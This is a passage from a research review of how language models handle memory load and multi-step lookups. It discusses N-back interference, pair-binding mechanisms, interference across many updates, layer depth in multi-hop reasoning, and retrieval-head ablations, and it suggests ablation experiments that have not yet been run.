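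Such a drop can have causes other than memory. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that some models do an easier task than the one in their instructions. Qwen 1.5 14B Chat retrieved the right letter only 9% of the time in the 2-back task because it kept applying the 1-back rule, comparing each letter with the one just before it. Gemma 2 27B began correctly but drifted to the 1-back rule about halfway through. Llama 3.1 70B kept to the task, but its retrieval accuracy gradually fell from 99% at 2-back to 57% at 10-back.

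Gong checked for drift by finding the rule that best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule was the correct one in 76 of 90 combinations of model and load, and the exceptions were all small models at N = 4 or higher. Drift therefore can't explain the fall from N = 1 to N = 3. An ablation could also cause drift, so a researcher would need to repeat this check on the ablated models.

### Finding the right letter and using it

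Gong compared two explanations for the errors. Attention might be too imprecise, so that the model reads a neighbouring letter by mistake. Or the model might find the right letter, but the content of other letters interferes with its decision.

The missed matches support the interference explanation, because the model answered "no match" even though its attention heads had usually located the right letter. In the median model, the five most important heads gave the right line at least as much attention as either neighbour on 84% of misses at N = 2, and on more than 90% at N = 3 and 4.

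When a model wrongly accepted a lure, by contrast, a neighbouring line had received more attention than the right line in 91–96% of cases. The heads seem to search for an earlier copy of the current letter, and on lure trials that copy is in the wrong place. To reject the lure, the model needs information about how far back the copy was.

The models' activations contained the information needed to tell matches from lures. Gong trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate the two. Given a random match and a random lure, the median probe scores the match higher almost 100% of the time at N = 2 and 98% at N = 3. The models' own preference for answering "match" is stronger for the match only 63% and 58% of the time. A probe can't show that a model uses the information, and these models evidently made little use of it.

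### What the interventions did at each load

The table shows the median change in d′ at each load, calculated from Gong's results for individual models. It leaves out two cases at N = 4 in which the undamaged model was close to guessing.

| Intervention | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (d′ itself) | 1.93 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| Replace ten key heads with their average | −1.36 | −0.93 | −0.66 |
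| Replace ten random heads with their average | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Sharpen the attention of three key heads | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Remove half of the other letters' content | +0.59 | +0.71 | +0.44 |

Across all three loads combined, the medians are −0.93 for the key heads, 0.00 for random heads, +0.05 for sharper attention and +0.60 for removing half of the other letters' content.

Ablating the key heads does not reduce d′ more as *N* grows. The absolute loss halves between N = 2 and N = 4, while the median loss as a share of the undamaged model's d′ stays nearly constant, at 73%, 71% and 67%. A necessary computation with no spare capacity would produce roughly this pattern. A floor effect could also produce it, because many of the smaller models were close to chance after the ablation, so their d′ could hardly fall further.

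Five models give a better test because they stayed far from the floor, with a d′ above 0.9 at N = 2 even with the heads ablated. Of these, only Qwen2.5-1.5B lost a larger share of its d′ at each higher load (35%, 53% and 66% at N = 2, 3 and 4). Qwen2.5-14B, for example, lost 20%, 11% and 16%. There is no consistent sign that these heads have spare capacity at N = 2 that is used up by N = 4.

Ablating ten heads also removes a very different share of the heads in different models. It removes about a fifth of the 48 heads in Pythia-70M, where ablating even ten random heads did harm (1.08 at N = 2 and 1.28 at N = 3), but only about 0.5% of the 1,920 heads in Qwen2.5-14B. Gong found that the ablation did less harm in larger models and concluded that these models spread the task over more heads. Measuring the harm in each model as the number of ablated heads rises from one to several hundred would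 show whether the larger models have spare capacity or whether the ablation missed more of the relevant heads.

Sharper attention helped so little because the heads were already close to their best setting. Gong tried seven temperatures for all the heads at once, at N = 2 and 3. Attention slightly flatter than normal worked best in 19 of 30 cases, and sharper attention in only 2.

### Why removing something can help

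To reduce interference, Gong found the 19 directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 letters used in the task. For each judgement, Gong then halved every earlier letter's content along those directions, except for the letter *N* places back. The model could still locate the affected letters but had more difficulty identifying them.

This raised d′ in 42 of 43 cases. At N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate rose only from 81% to 83%. Qwen2.5-14B reached a d′ of 3.38 at N = 3, better than its unaided 2.42 at N = 2. Removing 19 random directions had almost no effect (−0.03), while removing the right letter's content sharply reduced performance (−1.54). *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) had earlier reported better performance after removing single letter directions, but when Gong repeated this,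 the median gain was only 0.11.

Gong derives the gain from a formula, which in simpler symbols is

d′(α) = (S + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²D² + Z²)

*S* is the separation between matches and non-matches that the right letter's content produces. *β* is the separation that the other letters add, which is negative if lures make non-matches look like matches. *D* is the size of the random variation from the other letters, *Z* is the size of the variation from everything else, and *α* is the fraction of the other letters' content that the researcher removes. With *S* = 3, *β* = −1 and *D* = *Z* = 1, *d′* is 1.41 at *α* = 0, 2.24 at *α* = 0.5 and 3.00 at *α* = 1.

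The median gain was +0.60 at half removal but only +0.46 at complete removal. By the formula, complete removal should always be best when β is zero or negative, because removing more content raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. Gong acknowledges that the formula does not explain the result. It assumes that the intervention does not change *S* or *Z*. If *S* fell to 2.8 at half removal and to 2 at complete removal, d′ would be slightly higher at half removal (2.06) than at complete removal (2.00). *S* could fall this way if the heads need the identity of the other letters to rule them out, but no one has tested this.

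A model that treats capacity as a simple pool doesn't predict these gains, because removing part of the pool could never improve performance. It could explain them if the other letters' content counted as demand, so that removing it lowered the load. But *N* would then be a poor measure of load, because the same number of earlier letters competes at every *N*. The number of letters more recent than the right one does grow with *N*, from one at *N* = 2 to five at *N* = 6. Xiong found that errors tend toward recent letters, which would explain why a higher *N* is harder.

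Gong trained small transformers on the task from scratch, and one with only two layers reached a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every load from 1 to 6, so the transformer architecture does not impose a limit of a few letters either. The limit in the pretrained models therefore seems to come from how they use the letters they have found.

### Three ways to look up a pair

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, given a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", models combine three ways of looking up one member of a pair from the other.

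In the positional mechanism, the model identifies the second clause as the one the question is about and returns the person or food from that clause. In the lexical mechanism, it searches using the word in the question. For "What does Ann love?", it looks for the word that carries a trace of "Ann". The model can store that trace at "pie" because it processes "pie" after "Ann".

The lexical mechanism fails for "Who loves pie?" because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the position of "Ann" can't hold information about "pie", which comes later. For such questions the model relies more on the reflexive mechanism. It stores a pointer to "Ann" at the position of "pie" in the list. When "pie" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to "Ann".

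To see which mechanism decides an answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an interchange intervention, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. The first prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the state at the end of the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism then leads to a different food:

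- Position points to the second clause, so the answer is jam.
- The lexical signal is "Ann", and in the first prompt Ann loves ale.
- The reflexive pointer leads directly to "pie".

If the model still answers "tea", the copied state had no effect. To check that the reflexive signal was not simply the finished answer, the researchers changed the second prompt to point to "cod", which isn't in the first list. The model did not answer "cod".

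They repeated the main intervention in two models, gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, at every list length from 3 to 20. As lists grew, position steadily lost influence over the middle clauses, and the models' answers often came from clauses near the one position pointed to. The trend stayed much the same when they padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-clause list, so the number of pairs mattered more than the amount of text.

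Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote an equation that gives each clause a score. The positional term is highest at one clause and falls off on either side, more gradually in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single clause. For lists of 20, the equation's predictions agreed 95% with the probabilities that gemma-2-2b-it gave to the possible answers. The positional term alone scored 44%, below the 50% scored by giving every clause equal probability. Removing the positional term from the full equation lowered agreement to 67%. These results show how much each term helps to describe the model, but not how the model would perform without the corresponding signal.

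### Are two of the mechanisms a standby reserve?

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms determine more answers as the list grows and position becomes unreliable. The interchange intervention shows this by making the three signals point to different answers, whereas in an ordinary prompt they agree. When the answer follows position in a list of three, the other two signals may be inactive, as a reserve would be, or they may be just as active as in a long list but outweighed by a clearer positional signal.

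The intervention also replaces the signals instead of weakening them, so at full strength it misleads the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test intermediate strengths. To identify a reserve, a researcher would have to remove the lexical and reflexive signals, leave the correct position in place, and measure accuracy at each list length.

One of their experiments comes close, though it did not vary the list length. They copied in lexical or reflexive signals that pointed to words missing from the list, so the model could not follow them. The model then relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the clause that position indicated. A signal this imprecise might be good enough for 3 clauses but not for 20, which would produce the same pattern as a reserve.

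They also blocked attention from the word in the question to its earlier appearance in the list. Accuracy fell to 6% on questions that depend on the reflexive mechanism. This intervention does remove the link, but the link probably also carries the clause's position, so the result doesn't show how much the reflexive pointer contributes by itself.

### Does accuracy fall gradually or at a threshold?

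A shared pool with a narrow spread should produce a plateau followed by a steep drop. *Unable to Forget* tests an unusually wide range of loads. Its prompts give new values to 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "landform", in random order, and the model must report the last value of each. Psychologists call the harm from the earlier values proactive interference.

As the number of values per label rose from 3 to 400, accuracy in most models fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, so going from 10 values to 20 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. The curve had a similar shape when the model had to report more labels from texts of the same length, and when each value contained more words. One exception was grok-3-mini-beta, which stayed accurate for a while as the number of labels rose and then dropped sharply.

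Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test on 39 models in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*. Average accuracy fell from 94% with 3 values per label to 3% with 300, a 100-fold increase in load. The same fall takes only a 1.4-fold increase in the pool with room for 10 items and a spread of 1, and a 57-fold increase in the serial-error model, whatever the error rate per step.

The average is therefore much too gradual for a single narrow pool, but it combines models with very different limits. Chattaraj and Raj also found that individual runs weren't smooth. With 200 or more values per label, a run usually scored either above 85% or below 5%. They interpret this as a sign that one value gets all of the attention. They excluded runs in which the model gave values for fewer than half of the labels, so missing answers alone can't explain the low scores.

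*Unable to Forget* attributes the similar curves for different kinds of load to a single limited resource. Similar curves are weak evidence for this, because separate resources could run out in the same way. Chattaraj and Raj found that models' ability to recall last values correlated only weakly (0.21) with their ability to recall first values from the same texts. OpenAI's o1 ranked first of the 39 models on first values and 35th on last values. If a single capacity governed both, the rankings should be much closer.

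### Competition without a limited store

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, give a reason why accuracy could fall gradually even though the model never runs out of room. Suppose an attention head gives the current value a score that is higher by *m* than the score of each of *k* old values. The share of attention on the current value, compared with the old ones, is then

e^m / (e^m + k)

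With m = 4, the current value gets 93% of the attention when there are 4 old values, 77% with 16, 46% with 64 and 18% with 256. The model still has the current value, but the old values together draw more of the attention as their number grows.

The equation also predicts the effect of a graded ablation, although Guo and colleagues did not use it this way. If a dose α reduces the advantage from *m* to (1 − α)m, the current value's share falls to one half at a dose of 1 − ln(k)/m. For m = 4, this dose is 0.65 with 4 old values and 0.31 with 16. The tolerable dose falls with load, as it would if the items drew on a shared pool, but here no resource is used up. Varying dose and load together could still distinguish the two explanations. If items compete for attention, the tolerable dose drops by the same amount each time the load doubles, whereas if they draw on a pool, it drops by the same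 amount for each added item.

Their experiments support the idea of competition. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on texts of the same length without updates, and 331 of its 333 wrong answers with updates were old values of the right variable. In a separate set of dialogues, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model made a mistake. Guo and colleagues then shifted the attention of selected heads from the old values toward the current one. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%.

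That gain is compatible with the tiny effect of sharper attention in the N-back task, because sharpening strengthens whatever a head already favours, including a lure. Guo and colleagues instead used a program that had the position of the current value. Removing distracting letters in the N-back task also required the right position. Using the program and removing the letters both help to locate the problem, but neither shows that a model could solve it unaided.

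Guo and colleagues also removed the heads that promote old values in Pythia-160M. This corrected 38.4% of the answers that had returned an old value, while removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%. An ablation can therefore improve performance on a task with many competing items, a result that none of the four models allows.

Stronger models tolerate far more updates. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. More complicated histories still cause errors. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, in which each operation could depend on earlier ones. Of 40 questions about the final state, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state.

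### A grid of precision and interference

In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) varied both this kind of load and the degree of damage to the model. They damaged it by quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Quantization affects the whole model, so it can't be used to find out what any one part does. They tested three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with an attribute such as a person's mood or occupation taking up to 64 successive values. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the load they chose for each model's main comparison.

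| Model | Values | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B scored at least 96% at every precision with up to 32 values, so the harm from 4-bit precision became obvious only at 64. This resembles a shared pool, but scores near the maximum can hide earlier losses. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati therefore also fitted log-odds across all loads and models. In that fit, the penalty for 4-bit precision grows from 0.14 with one value to 0.42 with 64.

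The penalty for 8 bits changes in the opposite direction, from 0.26 to 0.12. None of the four models fits both trends easily. The estimates for a single value are also unreliable because the models made very few errors there.

The effect also depended on the kind of item. When the values were numbers, such as temperatures or page counts, the 4-bit models' disadvantage shrank as the load rose, and by 64 values the fit put them slightly ahead. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati suggest that coarser weights blur the differences between words with similar meanings. If quantization had simply reduced the number of items the models could keep apart, it should also have hurt their performance on long series of numbers.

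## What happens when the answer takes more steps?

A question can also become harder because it takes more steps to answer. The model might then run out of depth, the number of layers it can use one after another. To answer "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", a model has to find Jennifer's teacher before it can look up that person's instructor. If it finds the teacher in layer 5, it can't start the next lookup until layer 6. A model that must reply with a single token goes through its layers only once, so a long enough chain of lookups should need more layers than it has. Writing out the intermediate steps avoids this limit, because each written token goes back in at the first layer.

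Some of a model's layers could therefore be a standby reserve for longer chains. Two-hop questions, for example, might need only the first half of the layers. Researchers disagree about whether language models work this way.

### Looking up one link at a time

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts, such as who is whose teacher. The models saw every individual fact in training, but the test questions combined the facts in new ways. A 12-layer model learned to answer four-hop questions perfectly.

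To see how the model did this, the researchers replaced its internal state at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, with the state from a question that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in deeper layers still. The model was therefore following the chain one link at a time, from shallow layers to deep ones.

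They also trained models with fewer layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a smaller set of facts, where guessing would score about 2%.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

If we draw straight lines between these points, accuracy passes 50% at about 2.3 layers for two hops, 2.9 for three and 3.3 for four. Longer chains need more layers, though less than one extra layer per hop.

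This experiment tests every combination of depth and number of hops, but it does not ablate anything. Each model learned to fit its lookups into the layers it had, so removing layers from a trained 12-layer model could have a very different effect. For example, if layer 1 does the first lookup, removing it would probably ruin performance on both two-hop and four-hop questions, even with 11 layers left.

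More hops also make the task harder to learn. On the larger set of facts, three-hop questions required 10 times as many training examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions required 100 times as many. Training on the easier questions first reduced the four-hop multiple from 100 to 5. A model may therefore fail at four-hop questions because its training included too few of them, even if it has more than enough layers.

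### What the lower bound proves

Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers, *L*, for a chain of *k* hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here *p* is the number of bits in each number the model stores, *d* is the length of its internal vectors and *H* is the number of heads per layer.

The proof counts how much information can reach the end of the prompt. The question lists all the relations before the person's name, so information about the relations can reach the last four tokens only through attention. Each head delivers *d* numbers of *p* bits to each of these tokens, so the total is at most 4LHdp bits. For a suitable choice of two relations, at least 1.5ᵏ chains link people in different ways. Telling these chains apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LHdp must be at least k/2, which gives the formula.

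The bound is very loose. With 16-bit numbers, 768-entry vectors and 12 heads, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would not require a second layer until the chain had more than 1.2 million hops. The bound also assumes that the person named in the question does not affect where the heads attend. Without that assumption, a standard conjecture in complexity theory implies that some chains need more layers as they grow, but it does not give a precise rate. The evidence that four hops need about four layers comes from the trained models, not from the theorem.

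### When the answer appears before the links

Models trained on ordinary text don't always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions about real people and places with up to four hops. They copied internal states into a second prompt that asked the model to describe what each state stood for. For each link in the chain, they recorded the earliest layer whose description included it.

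At the last token of four-hop questions, Llama3-8B's answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average. The third link appeared at layer 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. Successive lookups would produce the opposite order. GPT-J-6B showed the same pattern over a narrower range, from layer 9.5 for the answer to 13.0 for the first link.

The model might have found the first link earlier in the text, at the name of the person or thing the question is about. In GPT-J-6B, the link did appear there by layer 5.4, well before the answer. In Llama3-8B, it appeared at layer 5.6, still after the answer. On two-hop questions, the first link appeared before the answer in both models.

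Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can guess a likely answer from the context without working out the intermediate links. For instance, if a question asks for an official language, English is a good guess even before the model has identified the country. They found some evidence that models use such guesses. In GPT-J-6B, disturbing early-layer activity at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing it at the subject's name did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. The effect was much weaker in Llama3-8B. These analyses covered only questions that the models got right, which favours cases where an early guess happened to be correct.

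The number of hops in a natural question is therefore only a rough measure of load. If an ablation does no more harm at four hops than at two, the model may have guessed the four-hop answer without following the chain. Invented facts, like those Yao and colleagues used, make such guesses much harder.

### Do the errors multiply?

Liu and colleagues' counts allow a simple check of the serial-error model, which predicts a constant success rate per step. The table includes only questions for which the language model could state every individual fact correctly. For questions with *k* steps, the success rate per step is the *k*th root of the accuracy.

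| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B, correct | 233 of 531 (44%) | 133 of 499 (27%) | 42 of 220 (19%) |
| Success per step | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Llama3-8B, correct | 609 of 1,029 (59%) | 330 of 807 (41%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |
| Success per step | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

GPT-J-6B fits the model very well, but Llama3-8B does not, because it was as accurate on four hops as on three. The difference between 0.74 and 0.80 is larger than chance would normally produce. This could be because some of the four-hop questions have answers that are easy to guess.

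Even GPT-J-6B's fit has a problem, because a success rate of 0.66 per step predicts 66% accuracy on one-hop questions, while the table includes only questions for which GPT-J-6B got every single-hop question right. Assuming that the errors come from joining facts together doesn't produce a constant rate either. A *k*-hop question has k − 1 joins, and the success rate per join would rise from 0.44 to 0.52 to 0.58 as the chain grew.

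Neither model was ablated, so these counts show only how accuracy changes with task load at zero ablation strength, which gives a baseline for an ablation. If an ablation lowered GPT-J-6B's success rate to 0.60 at every step, accuracy would fall to 36% at two hops, 22% at three and 13% at four. Accuracy far below 13% at four hops would suggest that the model had run out of some resource on the longer chains.

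### Do harder problems use deeper layers?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time, passing the residual stream to the next layer unchanged. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly altered what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers and almost none on the processing of later tokens.

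However, skipping layers in the second half changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much as skipping earlier layers did. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the later layers mostly refine the choice of the next token and don't produce intermediate results for other layers to build on.

To compare easy and hard problems, they computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect, eₗ:

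depth score = Σ l × eₗ / Σ eₗ

If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2, and if the effects are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. The test used 20 problems from each of the five difficulty levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 20 MQuAKE questions at each hop count. The score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

This result is weaker evidence against a reserve than it seems. The score measures the average position of the important layers, not how much the model depends on them. If a hard problem doubled the effect of every layer, the score would stay the same, so it would not detect a shared pool spread over the whole model. The score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it would largely miss the lookups in Yao and colleagues' model, which all took place at the last token before the answer.

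They also tested the order of the steps more directly by erasing the information at one token and one layer, replacing the internal state there with an average. All the numbers in a sum stayed important until about the middle of the model, then stopped mattering at the same time. A model that worked from left to right should still need the last numbers in deeper layers, after it had finished with the first ones. Small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use deeper layers for later steps, but finetuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same problems made little difference.

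In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for the layer at which a model switches from building up information to refining its prediction. They tested 12 models based on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on everyday sentence completion, GSM8K and AIME24. They found that this layer was not consistently deeper on harder tasks.

The position of the switch depended far more on how Hu and colleagues defined it than on the task. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, one definition put it at layers 43, 46 and 46 on the three tasks, and another put it at layers 60, 57 and 59. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second definition put it at layers 20, 1 and 24. They acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable, and the three tasks also differ in kind.

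### Family stories with 2 to 10 hops

Curth and colleagues controlled the load better. Their family stories contain no distracting facts, and each answer is only one token long. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories at each hop count.

Curth and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the internal state after any layer directly into a prediction. Since layers only add to the residual stream, an early readout gives exactly the prediction the model would make if it skipped every later layer. Although they present the readouts as a way to observe the model, their accuracy curves also form a dose-load grid, in which the dose is the number of final layers skipped.

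Readouts from about the first two thirds of the layers rarely gave a family relation, whatever the number of hops. Removing more than roughly the last third of the layers would therefore make the model fail on even the easiest stories. The earlier states may not yet be in a form that the output layer can convert into words, so these readouts don't prove that the model hasn't worked out the relation.

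Within the last third of the layers, the results depended on the model. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every hop count, though it was poor throughout. In four of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. These models could therefore lose more of their final layers before failing on short stories than before failing on long ones.

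A standby reserve would produce this pattern, but losing part of a shared pool can produce it too. Suppose every layer adds 1 point to the right answer's score, and a wrong answer starts 3 points ahead on a short story and 6 ahead on a long one. The right answer takes the lead after 4 layers in the short story and 7 in the long one, even though each layer adds the same amount in both.

The last layers sometimes lowered accuracy. On 10-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy reached up to 50% at intermediate layers, then fell to 10% at the end, where its top choice was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model was suited to a different prompt format. If so, removing its last layers would improve its answers, but the gain would be unrelated to reasoning.

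### How information moves through the stories

An early readout shows when an answer becomes readable, but not when the model gathers the facts it needs. To study when that happens, Curth and colleagues used causal patching. They took stories about brothers and sisters and changed one relation, such as "brother" to "father", so that the answer changed too. They then copied a single internal state from the original run into the changed one and measured how much this restored the original answer.

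If copying the state at the changed word restores the answer, the information in that word has not yet moved to the rest of the text. In longer stories, copying stopped restoring the answer at earlier layers, so the information moved sooner. It also reached the final token at earlier layers on average. Curth and colleagues suggest that this could leave more layers for working out the answer.

Longer stories in this test required little extra reasoning, because a brother's brother is usually another brother. In a repeat of the test with more varied relations, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final token earlier.

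The evidence was clearer after Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. They changed only the attention weights in one version, with a method called LoRA that makes limited adjustments, and every weight in the other. Both versions learned the task, and patching showed that both spread the computation over more layers for longer stories.

In the early readouts, only the fully finetuned models solved short stories at shallower layers than long ones. These models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any they were trained on, and lost their general language ability. The LoRA models kept that ability and handled the longer stories without losing accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully finetuned models had learned to use all their layers on the training stories, leaving no spare layers for longer ones. They did not test this against another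 possible explanation, overfitting to the training lengths, which would have the same result.

### Why the studies disagree

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model can't explain their disagreement. Csordás and colleagues found no change in the model's depth score on harder problems, while Curth and colleagues found that it reached plausible answers earlier on short stories.

The two findings can both be true because the depth score measures how heavily later tokens rely on each layer's work, while the early readout measures when the answer becomes readable at a single token. A model could use its late layers to work out a difficult answer without passing anything on to later tokens. The answer would then become readable later, but the depth score would not change.

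Curth and colleagues also argue that averaging over many tokens can hide an effect, as in Hu and colleagues' study. Most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict even when the problem is hard. If 5% of the tokens used 10 extra layers, the average would rise by only half a layer.

MQuAKE's guessable answers could add to the difference. If a model guesses the answer to a four-hop question from its wording, it doesn't need more layers than it would for two hops. The family stories contain fewer such clues, though the model can still guess among 14 relations.

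### Searching for layers to skip or repeat

In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) instead look for a better sequence of layers for each question. Layers can be skipped or repeated, and each sequence is called a program. A program might skip layer 7 and run layers 12 and 13 twice. They searched for programs that led four models to the right answer on mathematics problems at five difficulty levels. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B solved with at least one program of each kind.

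| Difficulty | Normal order | Skipping only | Repeating only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 52.6 | 58.3 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 41.9 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 30.2 | 55.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

Across all four models, 71.9% of the problems a model already solved had a successful program shorter than normal. The same was true of 34.0% of the problems a model first got wrong and the search corrected. Solving harder problems generally involved more skipping or repeating of layers.

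Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated the search in six models and confirmed most of these patterns. In five of the six, the share of solvable problems that needed repeated layers rose from the easiest level to the hardest. The models had only 50 tokens for each answer, so they could not write out a long solution.

### Why a search with the answer key proves little about normal use

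The search checks every program against the known answer and keeps those that succeed, so it can benefit from luck. Its success on easy problems therefore doesn't by itself show that they leave many layers unused. If 100 programs each had an independent 2% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. Real programs are not independent, but trying more of them still gives a model more chances to be right.

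Westerhoff and colleagues found that a fixed set of 100 programs solved 72% of the problems on average if a success by any one of them counted, compared with 28% for the normal order. But when they chose a single program for each difficulty level in advance, it gave a clear gain only in Qwen3-32B, where it helped the model answer before the 50-token limit and did not improve its reasoning.

Li and colleagues also trained a small network to choose a program without access to the answer, and reported higher accuracy. In the replication, when the prompt already set the answer format, the network's first choice was always the normal order. With the original prompt, the network helped only by correcting badly formatted answers, and a single fixed program helped more.

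Westerhoff and colleagues took programs that had corrected a wrong answer with several changes and undid one change. The answer became wrong again 45–67% of the time, depending on the model. In five of the six models, this rate was about the same at every difficulty level.

Even a reliable shorter program would not show that the skipped layers are normally idle, because those layers could be part of a shared pool with spare capacity. The search also penalises long programs, so it favours shorter ones whenever they work.

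A fairer test removes the same layers for every problem. Li and colleagues included one method that does this, ShortGPT, for comparison. It lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 51.1% to 16.3% at the easiest level and from 26.1% to 5.3% at the hardest. The model therefore kept 32% of its original accuracy on the easiest problems and 20% on the hardest. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 33% and 28%. These layers were clearly necessary even for easy problems, although formatting errors may account for part of the loss.

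### Which combinations have researchers measured?

The table lists the parts of a grid of missing layers and task difficulty that these experiments cover.

| Method | Amount removed | Loads | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training shallower models | All but 2, 3, 4 or 5 layers | 2, 3 and 4 hops | Accuracy |
| Reading out the answer early | Any number of final layers | 2 to 10 hops | Accuracy |
| Skipping single layers | 1 layer, at each depth | MQuAKE hops, 5 levels of MATH | Effect on later layers and tokens |
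| Deleting the same layers every time | 1 fixed set per model | 5 difficulty levels | Accuracy |
| Searching for a program per problem | Total length capped at 90–115% of normal | 5 difficulty levels | Accuracy of the best program |

Only the early readouts combine many doses with many hop counts and measure accuracy in an already trained model. They always remove layers from the end, so they can't show what happens when the middle layers are missing but the final ones remain to turn the result into a word. Anthropic's ablations on two-hop questions don't show this either, because they remove certain directions and leave the layers running.

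Westerhoff and colleagues varied ablation strength by skipping every possible block of adjacent layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Accuracy collapsed when the skipped block included layer 6, while skipping layers after layer 25 did little harm. But they used one set of multiple-choice questions and did not separate the questions by difficulty.

The missing experiments would remove the same middle layers for every story at each hop count. For example, a researcher could skip 1, 2, 4 and 8 adjacent layers in Llama-3.1-8B, starting at several depths, and test each version on the 2- to 10-hop family stories. If the model failed on the 10-hop stories but not the 2-hop ones when a block was skipped, the researcher would still have to skip a wider block to rule out that both draw on a shared pool.

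## What happens when the context grows longer?

Researchers can also raise the load by lengthening the text in which a model has to find a fact. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, they insert one sentence into a long document about something else, then ask a question that only that sentence answers. The model has to find one fact whether the document has 1,000 tokens or 100,000.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, traced this ability to a small set of attention heads, called retrieval heads. A head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on that token in the needle while the model is writing the same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies, so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to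 50,000 tokens and needles at ten depths. Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1.

### Ablating more and more retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues then ablated the heads in order of their scores. Once they had ablated about 50 heads, or 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads did far less harm.

The models lost parts of the needle before they lost all of it. One needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some of its strongest heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more disabled, it made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues concluded that each head supplies a piece of the needle.

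A shared pool could produce this gradual loss, but the study has only one dose curve per model, which doesn't show whether the longest texts failed first.

### A fixed set of heads is an uneven dose

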